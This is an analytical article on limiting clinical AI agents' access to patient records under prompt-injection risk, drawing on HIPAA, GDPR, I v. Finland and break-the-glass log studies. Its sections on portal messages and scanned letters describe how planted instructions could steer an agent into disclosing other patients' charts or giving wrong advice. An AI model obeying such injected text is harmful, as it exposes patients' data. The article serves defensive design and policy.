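# Least-privilege data access for clinical AI agents exposed to prompt injection

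## Health records, AI agents and prompt injection

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a person or program should get only the access its present task needs. Hospitals apply it loosely to their staff, mostly for good reasons, and rely on logs and disciplinary action to deal with people who misuse the extra access. They are now connecting language models to the same patient records. These models read messages, letters and scans from outside the hospital, which can contain instructions that the models then follow. Whoever planted the instructions can use the model's access, so the amount of patient data at risk depends heavily on access rules that hospitals wrote for human readers.

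### What a chart holds and who opens it

An electronic health record (EHR) is the hospital system that stores patients' charts, controls who can open them and logs who does. A chart holds diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, clinicians' notes and correspondence, along with the patient's name, address and insurance details. Drawing on his work as a general practitioner, Armitage (2025) points out in *Prompt injection attacks* that even a family practice keeps mental health data and safeguarding information (notes on people at risk of abuse or neglect) on thousands of patients. Under US law, health information that can be linked to a specific person is protected health information (PHI).

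In a single night, a triage nurse, two doctors, a radiographer, a pharmacist and a ward nurse may all look at the record of one patient with chest pain, and a billing clerk will look at it later. Hospitals can't predict exactly who will need a record, so they tend to use role-based access control, which grants access by job role, such as nurse or billing clerk, instead of person by person. The roles are broad because staff rotate between wards, emergencies don't wait for a permission request, and denying needed access can do much more harm than granting unneeded access. A doctor who cannot see an allergy may kill a patient within the hour, while a nurse who is able to open a neighbour's chart usually doesn't open it.

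Snooping means opening a patient's record without a work reason or the patient's permission. Hospitals mostly deal with it afterwards, through the access log, the EHR's record of who opened which chart, when, and what they did there. Some also restrict certain charts and add a break-the-glass override, which lets a user in after they see a warning and give a reason, with a review later. The law is stricter in places. European law includes a duty to prevent improper access, and the US privacy law HIPAA has a "minimum necessary" rule that limits PHI to what a purpose needs. However, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) note in *Accessed, never disclosed* that the HIPAA rule exempts treatment and works through roles, with no review of each request.

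All of this depends on people reading one chart at a time, knowing roughly what snooping is, and being able to lose their jobs for it.

### One portal message, step by step

A patient portal is a website or app where patients see parts of their chart and write to their clinicians. Nearly 90% of US health systems have one, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, which also reports that message volume rose 157% over its pre-pandemic level and has stayed high. The messages arrive in an "in-basket" inside the EHR, and clinicians often answer them after hours. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* describes the messages as medical questions, refill requests and scheduling.

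A clinical AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as record searches or messaging, while doing a task in a care setting. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes the general pattern as a loop in which the agent takes in an observation, retrieves what it has stored, proposes an action, checks it, carries it out and starts again with the result. Suppose a patient writes that her new blood pressure tablets make her dizzy and asks whether her last blood test was normal.

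1. The message arrives. Software passes it to the model together with the hospital's standing instructions, for example to draft a polite reply for a nurse. Outside text enters here.
2. The model asks for data. It produces a tool call, a request that software carries out, such as "return this patient's medication list". The model has no line of its own to the database. Other software receives the request, runs it under some set of credentials and hands back the result. This is where the agent reads patient data.
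3. The result comes back as more text. A column of potassium values is fairly harmless, but a note or a scanned letter may contain sentences that an outsider wrote, so outside text enters a second time.
4. The model goes round again. It asks for the blood test, perhaps for an old cardiology letter, until it has enough to answer. Each round is another read.
5. The model writes the reply. In a cautious design a nurse checks it and presses send. In a bolder one the agent sends it, books an appointment or writes to the pharmacy. Data can leave here.

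Data can also leave before step 5. An outward channel is any route by which an agent can send data to someone else, including a web request, which can itself carry data. An agent that looks up a drug interaction on a public website at step 4 already has an outward channel, whatever the nurse does with the draft.

The credentials in step 2 matter most in the list because they determine the reachable records, meaning the records the agent could read at a given moment, whether or not the task calls for them. With inherited access, the agent can read whatever the person it works for can read, which for a hospital nurse may be thousands of charts. The alternative is to give the agent its own, narrower credentials, usually an access token. A scope is a machine-readable limit on that token, stating which kinds of data the holder may read or change and for which patients. A hospital can also put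 a pre-execution gate between the request and the database. The gate is a rule or a second model that allows or blocks each tool call before it runs.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the live pilots, which ran mainly in the in-baskets of Epic, a large EHR vendor, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used. This is reassuring about what patients receive, but much less so about what an agent reads while drafting, since a nurse who checks a draft sees only the draft. Editing therefore cannot catch silent access, in which an agent retrieves PHI that leaves no trace in its final answer.

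### Why a model may obey a letter

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts them in material that the model reads for someone else. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injection, makes the same distinction. Its indirect attacks appear in documents such as a doctored guideline update, and the attacker controls neither the question nor the hospital's instructions. Instructions hidden in a patient's portal message are also indirect, even though the patient may seem like a user, because the agent reading the message works for the clinic. The same words would be direct if the patient typed them to the hospital's appointment chatbot.

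Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a problem web developers met in the 1990s, in which text that a visitor typed into a form ran as a command on the database. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database cannot treat the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and the hospital's instructions and the patient's letter are both part of that text. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the letter as data or training the model to give their own instructions priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes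 delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful but not a hard boundary.

There is a mathematical version of the argument. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model turns each token into the same list of numbers wherever the token came from. The word "send" looks identical in a hospital's instructions and in a stranger's letter. Now imagine an ideal detector that sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether its source was trusted. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest error rate it can reach is

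P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are distributed identically, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the ideal detector still errs 1% of the time. Only complete separation brings the error to zero. The remaining steps are that the untrusted text feeds into the same computation that settles which tool to call, and that finite training cannot cover the endless ways of rewording or encoding an attack.

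The theorem rests partly on an unproven assumption. Trusted and untrusted text obviously overlap at the level of single tokens, but a model's deeper layers also take in context, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there without proving it. The theorem rules out a guarantee of security from inside the model, but it does not estimate how often attacks succeed. Its exemptions are more useful to a hospital. The theorem does not apply where an external mechanism, one that the model's internal states do not directly control, decides whether a tool call may run. An EHR's access control can be such a mechanism.

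People who build and attack these systems are no more optimistic. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that ranks software security risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026. OpenAI, writing about its own web-browsing agent, said the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that someone with less privilege can talk into misusing its powers. Designers should then ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the portal agent, the answer depends mostly on the credentials in step 2.

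### Who can write into a chart, and who reads what comes out

Untrusted text is anything the agent reads that an outsider could have written. Almost all of it is innocent. In a hospital it comes from at least these people:

- patients, through portal messages, questionnaires and uploaded files;
- relatives with proxy access, a login that lets a parent or carer use the patient's portal account;
- referring clinics, whose letters and summaries go into the chart;
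- senders of paper or faxed documents, which a clerk scans and text-recognition software turns into words.

The last group is the least controlled, because a letterhead is easy to copy and a clerk filing a scan has little reason to read it closely. Text also stays in the chart, so an agent may read a letter from March while answering an unrelated question in November, for a different clinician with different access. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), a study of attacks on medical AI systems, assumes that the clinician's question is trustworthy, that the record isn't, and that the defender does not know which part of the record, if any, an attacker wrote. The study does not address how an attacker's text gets into the record, but it notes that such text is easy to write because the attacker doesn't need to know the patient's findings.

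Some of the people who read an agent's output also write the text it works from. The nurse sees the draft, and the patient and any relative with proxy access to the account see the reply. If the agent files a note, every colleague who later opens the chart can read it. If it prepares a referral or an insurance request, the text goes to another organisation.

### Three harms

An injected instruction can make an agent disclose other patients' data. The dizzy patient's message, or a message from someone posing as her, might get the agent to search for another person's chart and include its contents in the reply. The agent can disclose only the records it can read. Armitage warns that one successful attack in general practice could expose the whole practice database, and he is right if the agent can read all of it.

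The agent can also disclose the same patient's data to the wrong person. For example, a father with proxy access to his teenage daughter's account might write in about her asthma and get a reply that mentions her contraceptive prescription. Limiting the agent to one patient would not prevent this, because it used only her chart. This kind of harm does not require an attacker. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which an Otter meeting assistant joined a meeting of Ontario hospital doctors through an old calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation list, some of whom had left the hospital.

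The third harm is wrong clinical advice, such as when a planted sentence shifts a diagnosis or a dose. Both *MPIB* and *The Model Knows Better* are about this. It may well be the most dangerous of the three, but access control does little against it because an agent that can read only one chart can still give bad advice about that chart. The concern here is the two kinds of disclosure.

### How far hospitals had got by late 2026

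The most widely quoted figures come from *The Agentic AI Trust Gap*, a survey released by Imprivata on September 15, 2026. Vanson Bourne polled 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. According to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026), 28% said their organisation already had AI agents in production, 44% were running pilots or proofs of concept, and 21% expected to deploy within a year. Imprivata sells access-management products and in March 2026 announced one for governing AI agents in health care (Imprivata, 2026), so it has a commercial interest in hospitals believing that their agents are numerous and badly governed.

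*Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that AI tools or agents go live without formal IT approval "at least occasionally" at 72% of healthcare organisations. This does not mean that 72% of agents are unauthorised. Respondents also estimated that agents take part in 33% of clinical workflows. That is hard to reconcile with only 28% of organisations having agents in production, unless the question went mainly to those that already had them or respondents were counting pilots generously. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the Imprivata report gives no fieldwork dates, response rate or questionnaire.

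Other surveys suggest the same, though they measured different things. In *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*, Pogorelec (2026) reported that 70% of 151 health care leaders surveyed had found a tool built with AI handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. These tools were not necessarily agents. Wolters Kluwer (2026), also a vendor, reported that 40% of the health care professionals and administrators it surveyed had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. Together, the surveys suggest that by the autumn of 2026 agents were in real use in a minority of US health organisations and on trial in many more, and that IT departments were unaware of some of what was running.

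The Imprivata survey's least quoted figures, on the identities agents use, are the most relevant to prompt injection. Brinsa reports that 35% of the organisations run agents in clinical workflows under a clinician's delegated identity, another 46% mix delegated identities with service accounts (logins that belong to software), and only 16% use service accounts alone. A hospital can limit what an agent may do under a delegated identity, but if it hasn't, the agent reading the portal message can open every chart that the clinician can.

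## HIPAA's minimum necessary rule and the European duty to prevent access

US law mostly leaves the hospital to decide whether an agent may inherit a nurse's access to thousands of charts. European law is stricter as written, and one court judgment requires hospitals to prevent improper access. Legislators and judges developed both with human staff in mind, so applying them to an agent takes some interpretation.

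### What the US rule limits

HIPAA's Privacy Rule binds "covered entities", mainly health care providers and insurers. Its minimum necessary standard, which begins in section 164.502(b) of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), requires them to "make reasonable efforts to limit" PHI to the minimum needed for the purpose. A 2013 amendment extended this duty to business associates, outside companies that handle PHI for a covered entity, such as a vendor hosting an AI agent.

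The duty applies to uses, disclosures and requests, which have specific legal meanings. An organisation uses PHI when it handles the data internally, as when a nurse opens a chart. It discloses PHI when it gives the data to someone outside, and requests PHI when it asks another organisation for it. An agent's search of its own hospital's EHR is legally a use, even though engineers would call the tool call a request.

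Section 164.514(d), in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, gives the details. For uses, a hospital must identify:

- which people, or classes of people, in its workforce need PHI to do their jobs;
- which categories of PHI each class needs;
- any conditions that should apply to their access.

Under HIPAA's minimum necessary rule, a covered entity must make reasonable efforts to keep each class of staff within the access limits it has set for them. For example, a hospital might decide that billing clerks need insurance details, visit dates and procedure codes, but only for accounts with an unpaid bill.

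For routine disclosures and requests, the hospital can use a standard protocol that fixes how much PHI to send or ask for. For all others, it must set criteria and review each one individually. Wherever the minimum necessary standard applies, the hospital may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified the whole record as the amount reasonably necessary.

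Under HIPAA's minimum necessary rule, a hospital decides once for each role what patient data staff may access internally. It doesn't have to judge whether a nurse needed a particular chart at a particular time. Some researchers test whether each of an agent's tool calls was necessary, which is stricter than what the law requires.

The HITECH Act of 2009 told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to issue guidance on what "minimum necessary" means. According to Health Information & the Law's *Limiting Uses and Disclosures to the Minimum Necessary*, HHS's 2010 proposed rule asked for comments instead of clarifying the term. Under the Act's interim test, an organisation complies if, where practicable, it restricts itself to a "limited data set", which leaves out names, telephone numbers, record numbers and other direct identifiers. If a limited data set is not enough, the organisation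 follows its own minimum necessary policies. An agent answering a named patient can hardly work without identifiers, so its access depends on the hospital's own policies.

### What the treatment exception covers

HIPAA's treatment exception to the minimum necessary rule is narrower than people often say, though treatment is roughly exempt in practice. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) lists six exceptions, and the one for treatment covers "disclosures to or requests by a health care provider" but doesn't mention uses. Four of the other five do cover uses, so the omission looks deliberate.

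For treatment purposes, a hospital can send a chart to an outside specialist or request a patient's old records from another hospital without applying HIPAA's minimum necessary standard. The standard does apply when a doctor opens a chart in her own hospital, because that is a "use" of the record, and the treatment exception does not cover uses. The hospital must therefore define what information her role needs.

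HHS lets hospitals define "minimum necessary" generously. Its *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from 2002 and 2003, gives the example of a policy that lets doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment see "the entire medical record, as needed". The policy must state this explicitly and include a justification, but nobody has to review each use. HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, a set of short answers, confirms that a documented policy can replace case-by-case justification, so the legal limit on clinicians' access may depend on how the hospital words its policy.

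However, this guidance covers how much of a chart a clinician may read. It doesn't permit her to read every patient's chart, and "as needed" suggests that she should open only the charts her work requires. HIPAA doesn't clearly require the EHR to enforce this limit. The "conditions" on a role's access could be a technical control that restricts the clinician to her own patients' charts, or a sentence in the staff handbook, which wouldn't stop an agent that is following an attacker's instructions. This is probably the rule's most important gap for prompt injection, since an attacker who wants other patients' data needs the agent to be able to open many charts.

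### The rule applied to three agents

Suppose an agent drafts a treatment plan for a patient with heart failure. Reading the local chart is a use under HIPAA, so the hospital must have decided which categories of PHI the work needs. It can choose the whole chart, with good clinical reason, because an old allergy or a psychiatric prescription may change the plan. If the agent also fetches records from another hospital, the treatment exception exempts that request from the minimum necessary standard. US law therefore does very little to limit what the agent reads about its patient. Letting the agent open the charts of patients whose plans it isn't drafting is much harder to justify, but the hospital chooses whether to block this technically.

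An agent that schedules visits needs names, contact details, the type and urgency of each appointment, and perhaps a note that someone uses a wheelchair. HHS treats appointment reminders as part of treatment, but even if scheduling also counts as treatment, the minimum necessary rule still applies because its treatment exception does not cover internal uses. The hospital must limit schedulers to the categories of data they need, and it would struggle to justify access to the entire record. This restricts the kinds of data the agent can see, but the agent still has to see many patients' appointments to find a free slot. The name of a clinic can itself be sensitive, so an injected message that got the agent to reveal who was visiting the HIV clinic would do serious harm even without exposing any clinical notes.

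Billing counts as payment, so the treatment exception doesn't cover an agent preparing a bill. The hospital must limit what the agent reads to what it needs for billing. When the bill goes to an insurer, HHS exempts the data elements that the standard electronic claim requires from the rule, but nothing beyond them. If the insurer disputes the claim and asks for clinical notes, the hospital needs either a protocol for this kind of disclosure or an individual review. The hospital would break the rule if its agent sent out notes in an unusual case without review.

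HIPAA also lets a hospital treat another covered entity's request for PHI as the minimum necessary if relying on it is reasonable in the circumstances. If an attacker manipulated an insurer's agent into requesting too much, the hospital might send the data and still comply with the rule.

### How to class an agent

The Privacy Rule's duty to define roles refers to "persons or classes of persons" in the workforce. Software is neither, so hospitals can interpret the duty in more than one way.

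A hospital could treat the agent as the nurse's tool, so that the agent's reads count as hers and her role sets the limit. This suits a design in which the agent inherits her access. Alternatively, the hospital could write a separate entry for "portal reply agent" or "scheduling agent", with its own categories and conditions. The regulation wasn't written with such entries in mind, but nothing in it prevents them. A vendor that runs the agent and handles PHI for the hospital is normally a business associate. HHS explains that the vendor's contract can't authorise anything that would violate the Privacy Rule if the hospital did it. Business associate status determines some of the vendor's duties, but not which charts the agent may open.

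No regulator appears to have said which reading is right. The closest statement is an April 2026 speech by Paula Stannard, director of the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces HIPAA. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026), she said that the HIPAA Security Rule should apply to AI as it does to any other technology. OCR also named data leakage, data poisoning, and exposure of PHI without a business associate agreement as risks. These remarks don't address whether a hospital should give an agent its own role.

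A separate role for the agent seems closer to the purpose of the minimum necessary rule. A nurse's role has to cover everything she might do on a shift, including unplanned work. An agent with the same role would have access to PHI for tasks it never performs, since it may only draft replies to portal messages.

### Security Rule duties and the delayed amendment

The Security Rule is HIPAA's regulation on protecting electronic PHI, and it fits software better. Its access control standard, in section 164.312, limits access to the "persons or software programs" to which the organisation has granted rights. An agent can therefore have rights of its own. Four duties matter particularly:

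- *Unique user identification.* The hospital must give each user a unique name or number for tracking. If an agent works under a nurse's login and the log doesn't mark its reads separately, nobody can later tell which of them opened a chart.
- *Emergency access procedure.* Staff must have a way to obtain necessary records in an emergency. Break-the-glass can be part of this. The rule does not oblige a hospital to give software the override, and a cautious hospital could reserve it for people.
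- *Audit controls.* The hospital must record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic PHI. This should catch silent access, provided that the log covers each tool call and not only the finished reply.
- *Regular log review.* Section 164.308 requires procedures for regularly reviewing audit logs and access reports. It sets no fixed interval and no method, and how well such reviews catch improper access is a separate, empirical question.

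All four are mandatory. The Security Rule also has "addressable" specifications, including the detailed ones for granting and changing access. A hospital can replace an addressable specification with an alternative, or leave it out, if it documents why the specification isn't reasonable and appropriate for it. So a US hospital must log what its agent reads, but it has more latitude in deciding what the agent may read.

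A January 2025 HHS proposal would end this distinction. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* adds that it would require a comprehensive inventory of technology assets, which could help hospitals whose IT departments don't know which AI tools are running. HHS had planned to issue the final rule in May 2026. In July, McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reported that the government had reclassified it as a "long-term action" and moved the projected date to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that this date is only a projection. For now, hospitals that deploy agents do so under the old rule. Clark Hill thinks HHS may be considering a narrower version of the proposal. Stannard said in April that OCR would weigh the proposal against a White House cyber strategy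 that calls for "common sense regulation".

The Privacy Rule has moved faster, and towards more sharing. Stannard also said in April that OCR was evaluating adjustments to the minimum necessary standard. A 2021 proposal, then pending, would have added an exception for care coordination and case management, according to Fenwick's *HHS’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. HHS published the final rule on November 19, 2026, and it takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Organisations then have 180 days to comply, or 240 days from publication (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*), which gives them until the middle of July 2027.

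Anyone building a care-coordination agent should check the final wording of the proposed exception. The existing treatment exception covers requests by providers. If the proposed exception also covers requests by insurers, an insurer's care-coordination agent could request PHI from hospitals without a minimum necessary limit.

### A Finnish nurse's record

In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a public hospital that neither restricted access to patient records nor kept a usable log of who had viewed them. The applicant worked as a nurse in the hospital's eye clinic from 1989 to 1994. She was HIV-positive, and another clinic in the same hospital treated her. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew of her diagnosis. At the time, hospital staff had free access to a register of patients' diagnoses and treating doctors.

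She told her doctor about her suspicions that summer. The hospital then allowed only the treating clinic's staff to see a patient's records, and registered her under a false name. Her temporary contract was not renewed, and in 1995 she changed jobs.

In November 1996 she asked the county authority to find out who had read her record. The hospital couldn't tell because its system kept only the five most recent consultations, listed them by working unit instead of by person, and deleted those entries when the file returned to the archive. The hospital began to record every reader in March 1998, too late to help her. She sued for damages and lost. Finland's Court of Appeal believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks, but it found no firm evidence that anyone had read the record unlawfully, and it ordered her to pay the other side's legal costs.

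The European Court ruled unanimously that Finland had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids states to interfere arbitrarily in private life and can also require them to protect it actively. Finnish law already required hospitals to secure records against unlawful access, and the Court treated the hospital's clear failure to do so as decisive. It also thought it wrong to make the nurse prove who had looked at her records, since the hospital's poor record keeping prevented her from doing so.

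Finland had pointed out that patients could claim compensation for unlawful disclosure, but the Court held that this was not sufficient. The state had to protect records effectively in practice and "exclude any possibility of unauthorised access occurring in the first place". The applicant did not have to show that a particular colleague had opened her record. The Court awarded her €8,000 for distress, about €5,772 for the costs she had been liable for in Finland and €20,000 for her own legal expenses.

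It is debatable whether the ruling requires that staff who aren't involved in a patient's care be unable to open the record. The security engineer Ross Anderson, quoted in b2fxxx's *ECHR medical privacy landmark ruling* (2008), thought it did, and the sentence about excluding "any possibility" supports that reading. But in an earlier paragraph the Court said the nurse would have been in a better position if the hospital had either restricted access to the staff treating her or kept a log of everyone who opened the file. A hospital with broad access and a complete log could argue that its case is different.

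The Finnish government also argued that no hospital could verify every request in advance, because staff often need records immediately. The Court did not answer this directly. The more defensible reading of a duty to exclude any possibility of improper access is that hospitals need real technical limits, and that neither a right to sue nor a confidentiality policy can replace them. Read literally, the duty would be nearly impossible for an emergency department to meet.

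The hospital's log recorded which unit had consulted a file but not which person. A log that lists an agent's reads under a nurse's name has a similar defect, because it doesn't show that the agent read the file.

### European rules since the judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing. This principle, data minimisation, has no general exception for treatment. Article 25 extends it by requiring organisations to process, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose, and it explicitly applies this limit to how accessible the data are. This requirement is fairly close to least privilege for a single task. Articles 25 and 32 also leave room for judgement, because they call for "appropriate" measures and let organisations take cost and risk into account.

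Sweden has worked out in more detail what this means for a hospital. Its Authority for Privacy Protection, IMY, examined all of the country's county councils and regions, which run public health care there. Swedish rules require a care provider to analyse needs and risks before it gives anyone access to patient data. IMY found misunderstandings about this duty. Some of what it concluded would be awkward for an American hospital:

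- A provider can't base access only on professional category, or give everyone with the same type of licence the same profile.
- Training staff, having them sign confidentiality undertakings and checking logs do not replace the analysis.
- A patient's right to block access to their data doesn't replace it either.
- A policy stating that analyses should take place is not enough, since the provider must actually carry them out.

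The first point is nearly the opposite of HHS's approach, in which a documented role can justify access to the entire record. IMY was describing access for employees, but the same reasoning would count against giving an agent a nurse's access profile simply because it works for a nurse. The hospital would have to assess what the agent's task needs and what could go wrong, and the risks it considers should include text from outsiders.

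Regulators have fined hospitals over access rights. In 2018 Portugal's data protection authority fined the Barreiro Montijo hospital centre €400,000. The hospital had 985 active accounts with a doctor's profile but only 296 doctors, and doctors could open patients' files regardless of specialty. The hospital contested the fine in court. The excessive access was itself the offence. A service account that keeps a doctor's profile after a pilot project ends would create much the same problem.

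The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will let patients restrict health professionals' access to all or part of their electronic records, although a provider can override the restriction to protect someone's vital interests. Patients will also have a right to learn who accessed their data, when, and which data, including through automatic notifications. This information must stay available for at least three years after each access, and EHR systems will need a standard logging component to support it. The first of these rules, for patient summaries and prescriptions among other data, apply from March 2029, so they don't yet protect patients whose records agents read today.

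### Preventing access or punishing it

These rules reflect a disagreement over whether the law should require hospitals to prevent improper access or only to record it and punish the people responsible.

The main argument for recording access and punishing misuse, rather than blocking access, is that a block can keep out someone who needs the record in an emergency. Without blocks, the log and the threat of dismissal have to deter snooping. Overrides are meant to let staff past a block in an emergency, but if access is too restricted, staff will use them so often that the warning attached to them means little.

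On the other hand, a colleague who has read a diagnosis can't be made to forget it. By the time the Finnish hospital tightened its register, the nurse already believed that people knew, and she was compensated sixteen years later. Punishment also depends on someone noticing the improper access. IMY found care providers that told staff to look for an "unusual pattern" or "unauthorised access" in the logs without explaining what those terms meant. It considers log checks ineffective unless reviewers have guidelines on what counts as improper.

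The case for broad access with good logging is fairly strong for human staff, at least in emergency care, but much weaker for agents. The threat of dismissal does not deter an agent, and the nurse whose login it used may have done nothing wrong. The person who wrote the injected text is outside the hospital and may be impossible to identify. An agent can also read many charts before anyone reviews the log.

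An agent's needs are also easier to predict than a staff member's. The hospital knows in advance that one agent schedules visits and another prepares bills, so it can write narrow rules for them without guessing what might happen on a night shift. An agent that helps with treatment is harder to restrict because it may need almost anything in the patient's chart, but the hospital usually knows which patient is being treated and can limit the agent to that patient. This limit would occasionally get in the way, for example when a newborn's care depends on the mother's chart or when one person has two records by mistake. In those cases, a clinician could open the second chart herself.

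With preventive controls, a hospital would still need the log. If it discovers in November that a letter scanned in March contained hidden instructions, it will need to know which charts its agents opened in between and which patients to tell.

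## Break-the-glass in hospital logs from Portugal and Norway

Break-the-glass is a compromise between blocking a chart and leaving it open to all staff. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass, which anyone can break in an emergency, but not without being noticed. Logs from Portugal and Norway show that staff use the override far more often than emergencies could explain, and that hospitals seldom check how they use it. A hospital that restricts an AI agent's access will eventually have to decide whether the agent should get an override too.

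### How the override works

The details vary between systems, but an override usually goes like this:

1. A clinician asks for a restricted chart or document, and the EHR refuses because the access rules don't cover her.
2. A warning appears, explaining the restriction and the possible consequences of going on.
3. She gives a reason, from a menu or in her own words. Some systems also ask for her password again.
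4. The EHR lets her in, often for a limited time or to only part of the chart.
5. The system notifies a reviewer, such as her manager or a privacy officer.
6. The reviewer decides whether the reason was good enough, and can ask her to justify herself or start disciplinary action.

Software can handle everything up to step 5. Step 6 needs a person with time to spare.

US hospitals largely choose which charts to protect with break-the-glass. According to the American Medical Association's guide *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, HIPAA doesn't specifically require it even for the charts of a hospital's own employees, which colleagues might be tempted to open. The association prefers that hospitals offer it to employees who ask, because applying it to every employee's chart slows down the clinicians who treat them.

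### Genetic reports at São João hospital

A 2005 Portuguese law allows only health professionals whose specialty involves genetics to see patients' genetic information. São João in Porto, the country's second-largest hospital, took more than four years to implement the law in software. *From Legislation to Practice* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2010) describes the resulting system. The hospital authorised 11 doctors to open genetic reports directly. Anyone else who selected a report saw a warning about the law and had to give a reason to continue. The system recorded every attempt, including abandoned ones, and emailed a weekly summary to each user's superior.

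Three years later, Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, compared the logs from before and after the change. Between November 2007 and April 2009, when reports opened without an override, 842 of 1,001 accesses came from people outside the authorised group. Between May 2009 and December 2012, people outside the group made 5,608 attempts. After seeing the warning, they went ahead 3,071 times (55%) and gave up 2,537 times (45%).

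Unauthorised staff therefore opened more genetic reports after the change, about 70 a month compared with 47 before. The number of stored reports had nearly tripled by then, so the warning probably reduced access per stored report.

The 45% may still overstate how many people the warning deterred. A user who closes the window and tries again counts once as giving up and once as going ahead. In the first 15 weeks, Farinha and colleagues counted 130 unauthorised users, of whom 83 went ahead at least once and 98 gave up at least once, so at least 51 did both. Some may have decided differently about different reports. Others may have mistaken the warning for a software fault, which Farinha and colleagues thought likely at the beginning.

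Over the whole period, 93% of abandoned attempts ended with the user closing the browser and only 171 with a click on "I don't want to see this report". But Farinha and colleagues had already counted 156 such clicks in the first 15 weeks, which leaves 15 for the next three years. Unless one of the papers has swapped its figures, users almost stopped using the button. Ferreira and colleagues wonder whether users thought closing the window would leave no record.

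Users gave urgency as the reason for 40% of the 3,071 overrides, chose the menu option for people who belong, or should belong, to the authorised group for 27%, and typed their own reason for 33%. In about half of the typed reasons, users said they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. Six were blank, although the system was supposed to require a reason.

Three people made about one in eight of the overrides. One chose urgency as the reason 134 times out of 137, and another always claimed to belong to the group. The third typed the same words 124 times in under four years to say they had requested the patient's test. Ferreira and colleagues couldn't tell whether these users were snooping, being careless or missing from the authorised list. A short conversation with each would probably have settled it. Despite the weekly emails, the researchers were still asking in 2013 whether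 anyone followed up the stated reasons, and if so who and when.

### Norway's care decisions and their exceptions

Norwegian hospitals have had an everyday override, for charts that staff legitimately need but the access rules did not anticipate, and an emergency override, for threats to a patient's life or health. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on these overrides and found them too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the reasons were preset or uninformative.

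Røstad later analysed overrides at eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff used the everyday override 54,096 times, for 17% of all the charts they opened, and the emergency override 67 times, according to *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access control. Hystad also cites a project at Rikshospitalet, a large Oslo hospital, where the everyday override accounted for about 15% of opened documents. A third of the people who used it most did not consciously choose a reason from the menu.

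Norway's remedy is decision-based access, under which a job role alone doesn't open any chart. Someone must first have decided to give the patient care, and the decision must involve the person who wants to read the chart. In an example from the Norwegian standard for health records, a surgeon decides that a patient should come back for a check-up in a year and records this in the chart, along with the information the check-up will require. A year later a different doctor sees the patient, and the surgeon's decision gives him access.

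The EHR can record ordinary decisions automatically, so that admitting a patient gives the ward access to the chart. Normen's *Access control* (2015), a fact sheet for the Norwegian health sector's security code, adds that access must end when it is no longer needed, for instance when a procedure is over.

*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian study, simulated a large hospital with role-based access. Auditing every override was infeasible, and checking even a few percent was a very large job. The study suggested that decision-based access would help.

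Hystad studied actual use at Sørlandet, a hospital trust in southern Norway that switched in October 2012. In August and September 2013, its staff still used overrides 33,577 times, or about 550 times a day, and only 180 were emergency overrides. The most common reason was internal control or quality assurance (10,031 uses). Secretaries averaged about 20 overrides each over the two months, and senior doctors fewer than 8. Hystad concluded that exceptions remained extensive and that hospitals did not follow up the logs systematically. Sørlandet had also given staff wider ordinary access than it first intended, partly because staff found the overrides cumbersome.

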